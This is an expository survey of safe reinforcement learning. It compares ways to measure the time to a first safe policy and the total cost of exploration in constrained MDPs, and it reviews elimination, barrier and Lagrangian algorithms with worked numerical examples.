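# Time to a first safe policy and the total cost of exploration in safe reinforcement learning

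## What is measured: the first safe policy and the cost of exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by trying a policy, observing what happens and moving to a better one. Training is usually divided into episodes, which are runs of a fixed number of steps that each start afresh, such as one attempt by a robot to cross a room.

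Trial and error becomes a problem when errors do damage, as when a real car leaves the track rather than a simulated one. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must keep some measure of harm within a limit while they pursue reward. This section covers how many episodes such an agent needs to reach a policy that respects the limit, and how much harm it does in the meantime. An agent that explores boldly may find a safe policy early but do a lot of harm, while a cautious one may do little harm but take a long time. Each quantity can be defined in several ways, and the definitions rank learners differently.

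### The model and its safety limit

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities that govern which state follows when the agent takes a given action. Every step yields a reward and, separately, a cost $c$, which might stand for a collision or a unit of wear. If an episode has $H$ steps, the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ is

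$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and the expectation averages over the chance in the environment and in the policy itself. With $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward, the task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b.$$

A policy $\pi$ is safe if its true expected cost per episode, $J_c(\pi)$, is at most the threshold $b$. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition. The agent starts without the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute $J_c(\pi)$ and can only estimate it from the episodes it has seen.

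*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark, describes a limit on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted formulation in the field. This is a fairly lenient notion of safety. Under the benchmark's threshold of $b = 25$, a policy that has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,200 in the other is safe, because its expected cost is 22. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven formulations, most of them stricter in some respect. The table lists six because it combines two that differ only in whether the per-step limit may change over time.

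| Requirement | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $J_c(\pi)\le b$ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}[\text{steps spent in unsafe states}]\le v$ |
| Chance of any unsafe state | $\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe state in the episode})\le p$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_h,a_h)]\le \ell_h$ for every step $h$ |
| Total cost, almost surely | $\Pr\big(\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)\le b\big)=1$ |
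| Cost at each step, almost surely | $\Pr\big(c(s_h,a_h)\le \ell_h\big)=1$ for every step $h$ |

"Almost surely" means with probability one, so even an unlucky episode must meet the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) imposes limits of this kind both during and after training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as the applications that need them.

Some of these conditions imply others. The chance of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in such states, so a policy that keeps expected unsafe steps below 0.05 also keeps the chance below 0.05. The converse does not hold. A policy that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of 100 and then stays there for 50 steps has a 0.01 chance of entering it, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more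 generally that an expected-cost limit can imply a probabilistic one if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent. A result about one kind of limit therefore needs a further argument before it can be applied to another.

### Having a safe policy: run, identified or kept

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the learner runs in episode $k$, out of $K$ episodes in all. The most literal reading of "time to first safe policy" counts the episodes before a safe policy first runs:

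$$T_{\text{run}}=\min\{k\ge 0 : J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le b\}.$$

This can be an accident. A robot that happens to stand still for an episode may incur no cost, and the learner may drop that policy in the next episode without having identified it as safe.

A person who wants to deploy the result needs more, namely a policy that the learner can point to. Write $T_{\text{id}}$ for the number of episodes after which the learner can name a policy $\hat\pi$ by a procedure that guarantees

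$$\Pr\big(J_c(\hat\pi)\le b\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. Identification often comes later than the first safe run, because costs are noisy and evidence takes episodes to collect (how many is a matter for statistical tests). It can also come earlier. A learner that builds a model of the environment may work out that some policy is safe before it has ever tried it.

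Proofs about identification often allow a tolerance. For example, *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose cost is at most $b+\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\varepsilon$, so the policy may exceed the safety threshold $b$ by up to $\varepsilon$. Giving the algorithm the stricter threshold $b-\varepsilon$ fixes this, but only if some policy has a cost of at most $b-\varepsilon$.

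Neither of these readings rules out later trouble. A learner may know a safe policy and go on exploring with unsafe ones, in the hope of more reward. So there is a stricter time, after which every policy that runs is safe:

$$T_{\text{keep}}=\min\{k\ge 0 : J_c(\pi_j)\le b \text{ for all } j>k\}.$$

This is the number of the last unsafe episode, which is known only after training ends. If the final episode is unsafe, the learner never kept a safe policy within the run.

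Theorists come closest to this reading with last-iterate convergence. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) defines it to mean that the shortfall in reward and the excess of cost over the threshold both shrink towards zero during training. The excess can do this without ever reaching zero. Suppose the policy in episode $k$ has cost $b+1/k^2$, where $b$ is the threshold. The total excess over infinitely many episodes is less than 1.65, yet every policy is unsafe, so on a strict reading of the definition the time to a first safe policy is infinite. In practice an excess of a millionth hardly matters, but theorems about small total violation do not by themselves establish when the first safe policy appears.

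### Counting the cost

The broadest measure of harm is total exploration cost, which includes cost that stays within the threshold:

$$C_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_c(\pi_k).$$

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) treat a sum of this form as the main quantity safe exploration should minimise, and distinguish it from the requirement that the final policy be safe. They also aim to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost.

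Cumulative violation counts only the part of the cost above the threshold. With $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero,

$$V_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-b\big]_+.$$

An episode below the threshold adds nothing to the total and does not offset violations in other episodes. The number of unsafe episodes, $N_K$, is an even cruder measure because it counts each episode with $J_c(\pi_k)>b$ once, however large the excess.

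*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if cumulative violation is at most $V$, then at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the threshold by $\varepsilon$ or more. This bound gets weaker as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. A cumulative violation of 900 could come from 60 episodes that each exceed the threshold by 15, or from 900,000 episodes that each exceed it by a thousandth.

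Many papers use yet another quantity, the signed sum, in which episodes below the threshold count as negative:

$$S_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-b\big)=C_K-Kb.$$

The right-hand side is the total exploration cost minus a constant, so the signed sum and the total cost always rank learners identically for a fixed number of episodes.

### Three learners, 200 episodes

Suppose the threshold is $b = 25$, training lasts 200 episodes, and all costs are true expected costs per episode. Learner A explores boldly, with policies that cost 80 for the first 20 episodes and 20 after that. Learner B explores less boldly and learns more slowly, with policies that cost 40 for the first 60 episodes and 10 after that. Learner C starts from a baseline policy, which is a policy known to be safe before training begins, and every policy it runs costs 22.

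| Measure | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes before a safe policy runs (and stays) | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Total exploration cost | 5,200 | 3,800 | 4,400 |
| Cumulative violation | 1,100 | 900 | 0 |
| Unsafe episodes | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Signed sum | +200 | −1,200 | −600 |

A reaches a safe policy in a third of the time and runs a third as many unsafe episodes, but B has a lower total cost and a lower cumulative violation. Which is better depends on the kind of harm. If every breach of the limit triggers a shutdown and an inspection, A is better because it has 20 breaches to B's 60. B is better if damage grows with the size of the excess, though by less than its mild early episodes might suggest.

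Neither A nor B beats C on any measure except total cost, where B overtakes C because its policies after episode 60 have very low costs. That result depends on when the count stops. After 100 episodes, B's total is 2,800 and C's is only 2,200, and the two are equal at episode 150. If the runs continued at the same rates, even A would have a lower total than C after episode 600. In this example, cumulative violation stops growing once all three learners are safe, so longer runs would not change it. When a study reports only total cost, its results therefore partly reflect how low the final policies' costs are and how long those policies run.

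C's row of zeros doesn't show that it learned anything, because a learner that repeated its baseline policy forever would score the same. A learner that starts with a safe policy always has a time to a first safe policy of zero. Since baseline policies usually earn poor reward, it is more useful to measure how long such a learner takes to find a safe policy that earns good reward. Theorists track this with regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always running the best safe policy.

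### How safe episodes offset unsafe ones

By the signed sum, B (−1,200) looks better than C (−600), even though B broke the limit 60 times and C never did, because B's 140 low-cost episodes more than offset its 60 high-cost ones. Whether that makes sense depends on what the cost stands for. If it is battery charge or a fuel allowance, savings in one episode do make up for overuse in another. Damage usually can't be offset this way. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions mechanical and thermal stress in power grids, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

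A fourth learner, D, alternates between 40 and 10 from one episode to the next for all 200 episodes. Its safe and unsafe episodes offset each other completely, so its signed sum is zero, even though 100 of its episodes are unsafe and its cumulative violation of 1,500 is the worst of the four. It first runs a safe policy after one episode but never keeps one.

D exaggerates a real pattern. Müller, Alatur and colleagues describe the same alternation and trace it to how a popular family of algorithms works. These Lagrangian, or primal-dual, methods add the cost to the objective with a weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls otherwise. The weight can overshoot, rising until the policy is needlessly cautious and then falling until the policy is unsafe again, so the policies circle the best safe one and may not settle on it. In small simulated environments, Müller and colleagues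 measured violations without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. By this measure, the unmodified methods did not bring violations under control, but their own version, which adds terms to damp the swings, did.

The distinction between cumulative violation and the signed sum goes back to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), who used the term "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They analysed four algorithms. They could bound cumulative violation for the two that solve a linear program in every episode, but only the signed sum for the two Lagrangian ones. A bound on cumulative violation implies the same bound on the signed sum, but not the reverse.

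Labels don't distinguish the two. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a quantity for its "bounded" case that resembles $V_K$ because it includes a positive part. But the paper sums the signed differences before replacing a negative total with zero. On that measure, A scores 200, and B, C and D score zero.

Regret has a similar weakness, since an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one and so offset reward lost in other rounds. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds this offset when choosing among controllers. It is at most the cumulative violation divided by the Slater margin $\rho$, the largest distance below the threshold that any policy can reach.

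Cumulative violation can also miss high-cost episodes, because $J_c$ is an expectation. Suppose D tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between its two policies, instead of alternating between them. Choosing by coin toss is itself a policy, with an expected cost of 25 in every episode, so D's cumulative violation drops from 1,500 to zero. Yet the machine still goes through about 100 episodes at a cost of 40 and 100 at 10. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) also replaces a fixed rotation with a random draw, a mathematically sound substitution, to turn a guarantee that allows cancellation into one that does not.

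For the same reason, it matters whether a study adds up expected costs or observed costs. Suppose each of C's episodes costs either 0 or 44 with equal chance, for an expected cost of 22. By the definition above, C's cumulative violation is zero. Applying the same formula to the observed costs would give an excess of 19 in about half of the episodes, or roughly 1,900 over the run. Both figures are correct, but they measure different quantities, so a reader needs to know which one a study reports.

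### What a guarantee can promise, and what it must assume

An exploration guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the policies run during training stay safe or break the limit by a bounded total amount. The strongest version promises that every policy is safe:

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_k)\le b\ \text{ for all } k\le K\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

No algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode without prior knowledge of the costs. Suppose a task has one step and two buttons, one of which costs 100 and the other nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. Its first policy presses the left button with some probability $q$. The expected cost is $100q$ if the left button is the bad one and $100(1-q)$ if the right one is, and at least one of these is 50 or more for any $q$. With a safety limit of $b = 25$, the first episode is therefore unsafe in at least one of the two cases. *Safe Exploration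 Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states the general point, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) makes the same point about per-step limits when the agent does not know the costs.

So methods with this guarantee begin with a baseline policy. Liu and colleagues and Bura and colleagues both assume that the learner knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the threshold and also knows that cost, although Liu and colleagues show that they can relax the assumption that the cost is known. The initial margin $d$ is the distance between the baseline's known cost bound and the threshold. For Learner C, $d = 25-22 = 3$, which is all the room it has for experiments at first. The margin $d$ cannot exceed $\rho$, because the baseline is one of the policies over which $\rho$ takes the maximum.

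*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity* suggests obtaining the baseline by imitating expert demonstrations, or by running an ordinary learning algorithm to reduce the cost until it falls below the limit. If that preliminary learning happens on the real machine, its cost belongs in the total, but a count that starts once the baseline is available leaves it out.

A weaker guarantee allows unsafe policies but bounds their total violation, either by a constant or by something that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In the second case, the average violation per episode tends to zero. This guarantee doesn't require a known safe policy, and Efroni and colleagues assume only that one exists. Several later methods also require a Slater margin greater than zero. Zuo and colleagues prove a nearly constant bound on cumulative violation without a known safe policy,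 though their algorithm's settings depend on the margin. For their bounded case, Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows an achievable safe cost but no policy that achieves it. Starting from a known safe policy does not always give the stronger guarantee. The 2023 method of Müller, Ramponi and colleagues starts from one with a known margin, but its bound on cumulative violation still grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

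A guarantee can also cover only the final policy, promising that it is safe, or within $\varepsilon$ of safe, with high probability. Such a result is about identification and does not limit the harm done during training. It suits a learner that trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm, or one whose owner will tolerate them. In some proofs, the "final policy" is an average or a random mixture of all the policies that ran during training. For Learner D, that mixture has a cost of exactly 25 and counts as safe, although half of the policies in it are unsafe. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the guarantee should hold for the single policy that people deploy.

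## Theory when no safe policy is known at the start

A learner with no baseline policy must search for a safe one by running policies that may be unsafe, so no proof can rule out harm. Known results instead bound how long the search lasts, how much harm it does, or both.

### Why some harm is unavoidable

In the earlier two-button task, the first press had an expected cost of 50 or more in at least one of the two cases, but there was no further cost because a single press reveals which button is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a harsher version called the Heaven or Hell problem, which it credits to earlier work by Plaut and co-authors. One of two actions has an unbounded positive reward and the other an unbounded negative one. The agent cannot tell them apart without trying them, so it can only guess. Because nothing limits the loss from a wrong guess,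 no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

The two tasks differ in whether the harm from a single mistake is bounded. Most CMDP theory assumes that it is. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so an episode of $H$ steps can exceed the threshold $b$ by at most $H-b$, and the next episode starts afresh whatever happened in the last one. Liaw and Plaut point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions relies on assumptions of this kind, which fail when one action can do irreparable damage. For example, a robot that burns out a motor in episode 3 does not start episode 4 afresh, so a bound on its total violation over 10,000 episodes is of little use.

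Liaw and Plaut's own model keeps the unlimited losses but lets the agent abstain. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may do arbitrarily badly on unfamiliar ones. They assume that the reward for committing changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the input changes, so the agent can use experience with one input to learn about similar ones. An agent that commits in the first round whatever the input can still have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

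Liaw and Plaut prove that when inputs are as far from the familiar one as the run is long, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the length of the run. Suppose $L=1$, the run lasts 1,000 rounds, and every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round, and abstaining gives no information about which. An agent that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the first case, while an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. Any agent's regret, averaged over the two cases, is therefore at least about 500.

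The other ways around the problem all supply the missing knowledge in some form. A designer can tell the agent the safety limit in full, provide a mentor it can ask, or give it a safe fallback action with a known amount of slack. The prior knowledge is less obvious in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* by Bossens and Bishop (2021). They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps expected cost within its limit throughout learning without being given a baseline policy. The algorithm explores rarely visited states and, when it risks exceeding its budget, switches to an escape policy that leads back toward familiar states.

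This result is consistent with the two-button argument. The algorithm computes its escape policy for the worst case in a set of models that must contain the true environment. With no information about a state, the set would have to include models in which no policy ever gets back. The proof also assumes that the budget covers at least one action, however costly. The two-button task violates that assumption, since one press may cost 100 and the threshold is 25.

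### Dropping an action at its first failure

If the harm from each mistake is bounded, learning safety from scratch can cause fairly little total harm. The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem without states in which the learner picks one of $K$ actions in each round. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), each action $a$ fails with its own unknown probability $\mu_a$. After each round the learner sees only whether the action failed. In the strictest version, an action is unsafe if it can fail at all. Suppose $M$ of the $K$ actions are unsafe.

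The algorithm picks one of the actions still in play and drops it for good if it fails. It never drops a safe action, because safe actions don't fail. To see how often it uses an unsafe one, let $n_a$ be the expected number of pulls (uses) of action $a$ up to and including its first failure. The first pull always happens, and with probability $1-\mu_a$ it succeeds and leaves the learner where it started. Therefore

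$$n_a = 1+(1-\mu_a)\,n_a,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n_a=\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of pulls of unsafe actions, whether or not those pulls fail. Adding up over the unsafe actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}]\le\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

This bound holds throughout the run, whatever rule is used to pick among the remaining actions. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada called the same count the "handicap" and contrasted it with regret. Finding the action with the highest reward requires trying inferior actions forever, with the total growing slowly, whereas eliminating unsafe actions takes a finite number of trials because no failure rate has to be estimated precisely.

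The detection time is the number of rounds until the last unsafe action is gone. Unlike the bound on exposure, it depends on how the learner picks. Suppose the learner picks uniformly at random from the remaining actions, and all unsafe actions fail at the same rate $\mu_a=\mu$. After $i$ of them have gone, $K-i$ actions remain and $M-i$ of those are unsafe, so a given round removes one with probability $\mu(M-i)/(K-i)$. The expected detection time is the sum of the expected waits:

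$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\frac{K-i}{M-i}.$$

Take 10 actions, of which 4 fail one time in five. Each unsafe action survives 5 pulls on average, so the expected exposure is at most 20 pulls. The four waits average 12.5, 15, 20 and 35 rounds, for an expected detection time of 82.5 rounds. The last wait is the longest because only one pull in seven goes to the last unsafe action. (The simplified formula in Castellano and colleagues' theorem gives about 68 rounds with natural logarithms, which is too low. It replaces $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\approx 2.08$ with $\log 5\approx 1.61$. The sum above comes from their proof.)

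The next table changes one number at a time. All figures are expected values at the moment the last of the four unsafe actions is eliminated.

| Actions | Failure rate of the 4 unsafe ones | Exposure (pulls) | Failures | Detection time (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 825 |

Adding 90 safe actions makes the search twelve times as long but doesn't increase exposure, because every extra round is a pull of a safe action. A lower failure rate raises both time and exposure, but the number of failures stays at four because each unsafe action fails exactly once before it is eliminated. Exposure is the right measure of harm if each pull of a faulty machine wears it down, but if only failures cause harm, the harm is the same in all three rows. In CMDP terms, each pull is a one-step episode and the threshold is $b=0$,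 so exposure is the number of unsafe episodes and the expected cumulative violation is 4 in every row.

Only safe actions remain after 82.5 rounds on average, but the learner can't tell when this has happened, because an action that fails once in a million pulls could look the same so far. To identify an action as safe, the learner needs to know the lowest rate at which an unsafe action can fail. If it knows that every unsafe action fails at least 20% of the time, 24 pulls in a row without a failure are good evidence that an action is safe, since an unsafe action would get through them with probability at most $0.8^{24}\approx0.005$.

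With that knowledge, a learner that needs only one safe action can find it with far less exploration. It picks an action at random and pulls it until the action either fails or gets through 24 pulls. If the action fails, the learner picks another. With 6 safe actions among 10, the learner tries an average of 4/7 unsafe actions before it reaches a safe one. This takes fewer than 3 pulls of unsafe actions and about 27 rounds in all, compared with 20 pulls and 82.5 rounds for removing every unsafe action. However, the one action it finds may earn little reward, whereas the full search lets the learner optimise over all six safe actions.

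### Allowing some failures

Most real actions sometimes fail, so Castellano and colleagues also treat the case where the learner tolerates failure rates up to some $\mu>0$. An action is then unsafe only if its failure rate $\mu_a$ exceeds $\mu$. Because a single failure is weak evidence that an action is unsafe, the learner needs a statistical test.

Their test adapts Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For each action, it keeps a score that compares two explanations of the action's record, a failure rate of $\mu$ and a lower rate of $\mu-\varepsilon$, where the slack $\varepsilon$ is a design choice. The score starts at zero, rises by $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ with each failure, and falls by $\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$ with each success. The learner drops the action when the score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable chance of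 dropping an action whose failure rate is at most $\mu-\varepsilon$. The test is one-sided, so it never confirms that an action is safe, and any action the learner has not dropped remains a candidate.

Suppose the learner tolerates a 10% failure rate and sets $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$. A failure then adds 0.69, a success subtracts 0.054, and the cut-off is about 3.0. For an action that fails 20% of the time, the score rises by 0.095 per pull on average, and the learner drops it after 31 to 39 pulls on average (a range, because the last failure usually carries the score some way past the cut-off). For an action barely over the limit, the score rises by only 0.021 per pull, and the expected number of pulls is between 145 and 179. In general it is roughly

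$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}},$$

where the denominator, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart.

Two changes can speed this up, but both discard more safe actions. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 cuts the number of pulls for the borderline action to between 78 and 112, but the test may then drop up to one in five of the clearly safe actions rather than one in twenty. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.09 cuts the number to between 21 and 37, but the protection for safe actions then covers only those that fail at most 1% of the time. An action that fails 5% of the time is well within the limit, but its score drifts upwards under these settings, so the test is certain to drop it eventually.

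Castellano and colleagues simulated the test on 1,000 actions with failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 20% and a limit of 10%, averaging over 16 runs for each setting. Larger values of $\alpha$ reduced both the exposure per action and the share of safe actions that survived, as the theory predicts. Losing safe actions matters more when there are few of them, since a learner with 500 can lose 100 and still have plenty, but one with only two might lose both.

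### Damage that arrives late

In a task with states, an action can do no immediate damage but make it impossible to rule out damage later. For example, a car can enter an icy bend too fast to be sure of avoiding a crash. Castellano and colleagues call a state–action pair unsafe if, after the agent takes that action in that state, no later behaviour can reduce the probability of damage to zero. Their constraint is that damage must have probability zero, which is much stricter than a threshold on expected cost.

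The barrier learner keeps a table of all state–action pairs, initially unmarked. In each round it picks an unmarked pair at random, tries it, and observes the next state and whether damage occurred. It marks the pair if there was damage or if every action in the next state is already marked. Marks therefore spread backwards from accidents to the decisions that led to them.

Suppose the car always skids after a fast entry, and that braking and steering in the skid both end in a crash. The learner cannot mark the fast entry as unsafe until it has crashed once by braking and once by steering. Until then, every fast entry it tries looks harmless and adds to its exposure. If more events separate the decision from the crash, the learner must go through more stages like this.

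Castellano and colleagues capture the delay with the lag $L$, the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the damage that reveals it. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a smallest non-zero transition probability of $p_{\min}$, the expected number of rounds before the table is correct is at most of order

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{p_{\min}}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

The same expression bounds expected exposure, but only because exposure can't exceed the number of rounds. In the bandit with 100 actions, exposure was about 2% of the detection time, so a bound on detection time can be a very loose bound on exposure. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose even for detection time.

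They also compare the safety bound with the number of samples needed to learn a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. That number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the safety bound has no such term. They conclude that learning what is safe is much more efficient than learning what is best. The advantage shrinks when dangerous transitions are rare, because $1/p_{\min}$ is then large. If the car slides off the road once in every million times it drives onto ice, the learner needs to drive onto ice roughly a million times to find out.

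A more serious restriction is that the proof assumes the learner can try any state–action pair at will. This is possible in a simulator, which can start a car in the middle of a skid, but not on a test track. For learning from ordinary episodes, the only evidence comes from simulation. Castellano and colleagues had a simulated robot steer around an obstacle in a walled square, on a grid of 3,528 states with 8 actions each. It learned its barrier over two million episodes, choosing randomly among the actions it presumed safe, and each episode ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. They then used the barrier to restrict a standard learning algorithm on a navigation task. The restricted agent reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while the same algorithm without the barrier reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 training episodes, and again in 49 after 50,000. This comparison measures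 the benefit of a finished barrier and excludes the two million episodes spent learning it, along with the collisions in them.

The method extends to tasks that tolerate a fixed number of damage events per run. The learner includes the number of events still allowed in the state and treats exceeding the limit as the event to avoid. This multiplies the size of the table, although Castellano and colleagues say that the increase can be avoided.

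### Expected-cost limits: a bound on violation alone

Elimination doesn't work for a CMDP with a threshold on expected cost, because one high-cost episode does not show that a policy is unsafe, and there are infinitely many policies to test. Algorithms for CMDPs instead pool data from all episodes to estimate costs and transitions, then use these estimates to evaluate policies they have never run.

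The bounded-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts with a known achievable cost $c^0<b$ but no policy that achieves it. (Its sibling, OptPess-LP, needs the policy as well.) It is a Lagrangian method with an extra safety allowance. In episode $k$ it behaves as if the threshold were $b-\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ starts out very large and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The weight $\lambda$ on cost follows the rule

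$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\hat J_k+\varepsilon_k-b\},$$

where $\hat J_k$ is a deliberately low estimate of the current policy's cost. The low estimate leaves room to explore, and the allowance $\varepsilon_k$ makes up for the harm that this optimism does.

At first $\varepsilon_k$ is so large that no policy can meet the tightened threshold. The weight therefore climbs in every episode and pushes the learner towards policies that it estimates to be cheap. Once $\varepsilon_k$ has fallen to half of $b-c^0$, at least one policy meets the tightened threshold with room to spare. The number of episodes this takes is of order

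$$\frac{H^4|S|^3|A|}{(b-c^0)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on how long the run goes on. In the proof, the early episodes may each exceed the threshold by as much as $H-b$. After that, the accumulated allowances cancel the growing part of the estimation error, and the total stays below a constant.

That constant can be enormous. For a toy problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and $b-c^0=2$, the expression above equals 625,000. Using the algorithm's actual formula for $\varepsilon_k$ instead, with a failure probability of 5%, gives about 2.2 billion episodes. The constants in such proofs cover the worst case, so the learner may well behave safely far sooner. But for most practical runs, the bound allows violations from beginning to end.

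The bound covers net violation, not time, so unsafe episodes can continue forever as long as episodes below the cost threshold offset them. The algorithm has no separate search phase or stopping rule, and it never identifies a policy as safe. The learner can calculate in advance from its inputs when the tightened threshold becomes achievable, but reaching that point guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, not that the learner is running it.

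### Searching for a baseline first

When no safe policy is known at the start, a learner can split its run into two phases. It first looks for a policy that is safely below the threshold, accepting violations during the search. It then gives that policy to an algorithm that needs a baseline, and this algorithm stays safe from then on.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi et al., 2024) introduced CV-OPS for settings where costs come from a fixed distribution but rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. CV-OPS assumes only that some policy is strictly safe. It first estimates such a policy and how far its cost lies below the threshold, which takes a number of episodes that does not grow with the length of the run. Once it has both estimates, it uses the policy as the baseline for a second algorithm, S-OPS. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial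 MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reports that this baseline has a margin comparable to the Slater margin $\rho$, the largest that any policy can reach, and that the total violation is of order $1/\rho^4$.

This improves on the previous bound in two ways. It bounds the cumulative violation without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and it confines violations to a search of limited length. However, the bound on violation depends steeply on $\rho$, growing sixteenfold if the most cautious possible policy has half as much room below the threshold.

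*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-part scheme for tasks with several rewards and possibly several cost limits. Its estimation phase does not use reward. One learning algorithm chooses policies that reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and a second shifts the weight towards whichever limit the policies are currently meeting worst. With a single limit, there is no weight to shift, so the phase only involves learning to keep cost low.

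After every episode the learner records the slack, which is the threshold minus the observed cost. Slack is negative in an episode that goes over the limit. The phase ends at the first episode $t_s$ at which the total slack for every limit is large enough that chance and estimation error cannot explain it:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t_s}\big(b-\text{cost}_k\big)\ \ge\ \beta\sqrt{t_s},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the size of the problem and, slowly, on $t_s$ itself. The learner can check this condition without knowing $\rho$. It can also expect to meet it, because once the policies are good the total slack grows by nearly $\rho$ per episode, while the right-hand side grows only with the square root. Setting $\rho t$ equal to a multiple of $\sqrt{t}$ gives $t$ of order $1/\rho^2$, which is how Li and colleagues' bound on the length of the phase depends on the margin.

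The new baseline is a random mixture of the $t_s$ policies from the estimation phase. At the start of each episode, one is chosen with equal probability and followed to the end. The mixture's expected cost is the average of their expected costs, which the stopping rule ensures is below the threshold. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy after the estimation phase is safe and the cumulative violation is at most $H t_s$ when the limit is on total cost per episode.

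A made-up run shows how the measures differ. Let $b=25$ and $\beta=50$, with episodes of 100 steps, and suppose that the learner's policies cost 35 for the first 100 episodes and 20 after that, with no noise. Every policy from episode 101 on is safe. But the total slack after episode 100 is $-1{,}000$, and it takes until episode 531 to reach $50\sqrt{531}\approx1{,}152$ and end the phase. Only then can the learner identify a safe policy. The extra 431 episodes add no violation, but they earn only whatever reward happens to come with low cost. The true cumulative violation is 1,000, while the proven limit, which counts every episode at the maximum, is 53,100.

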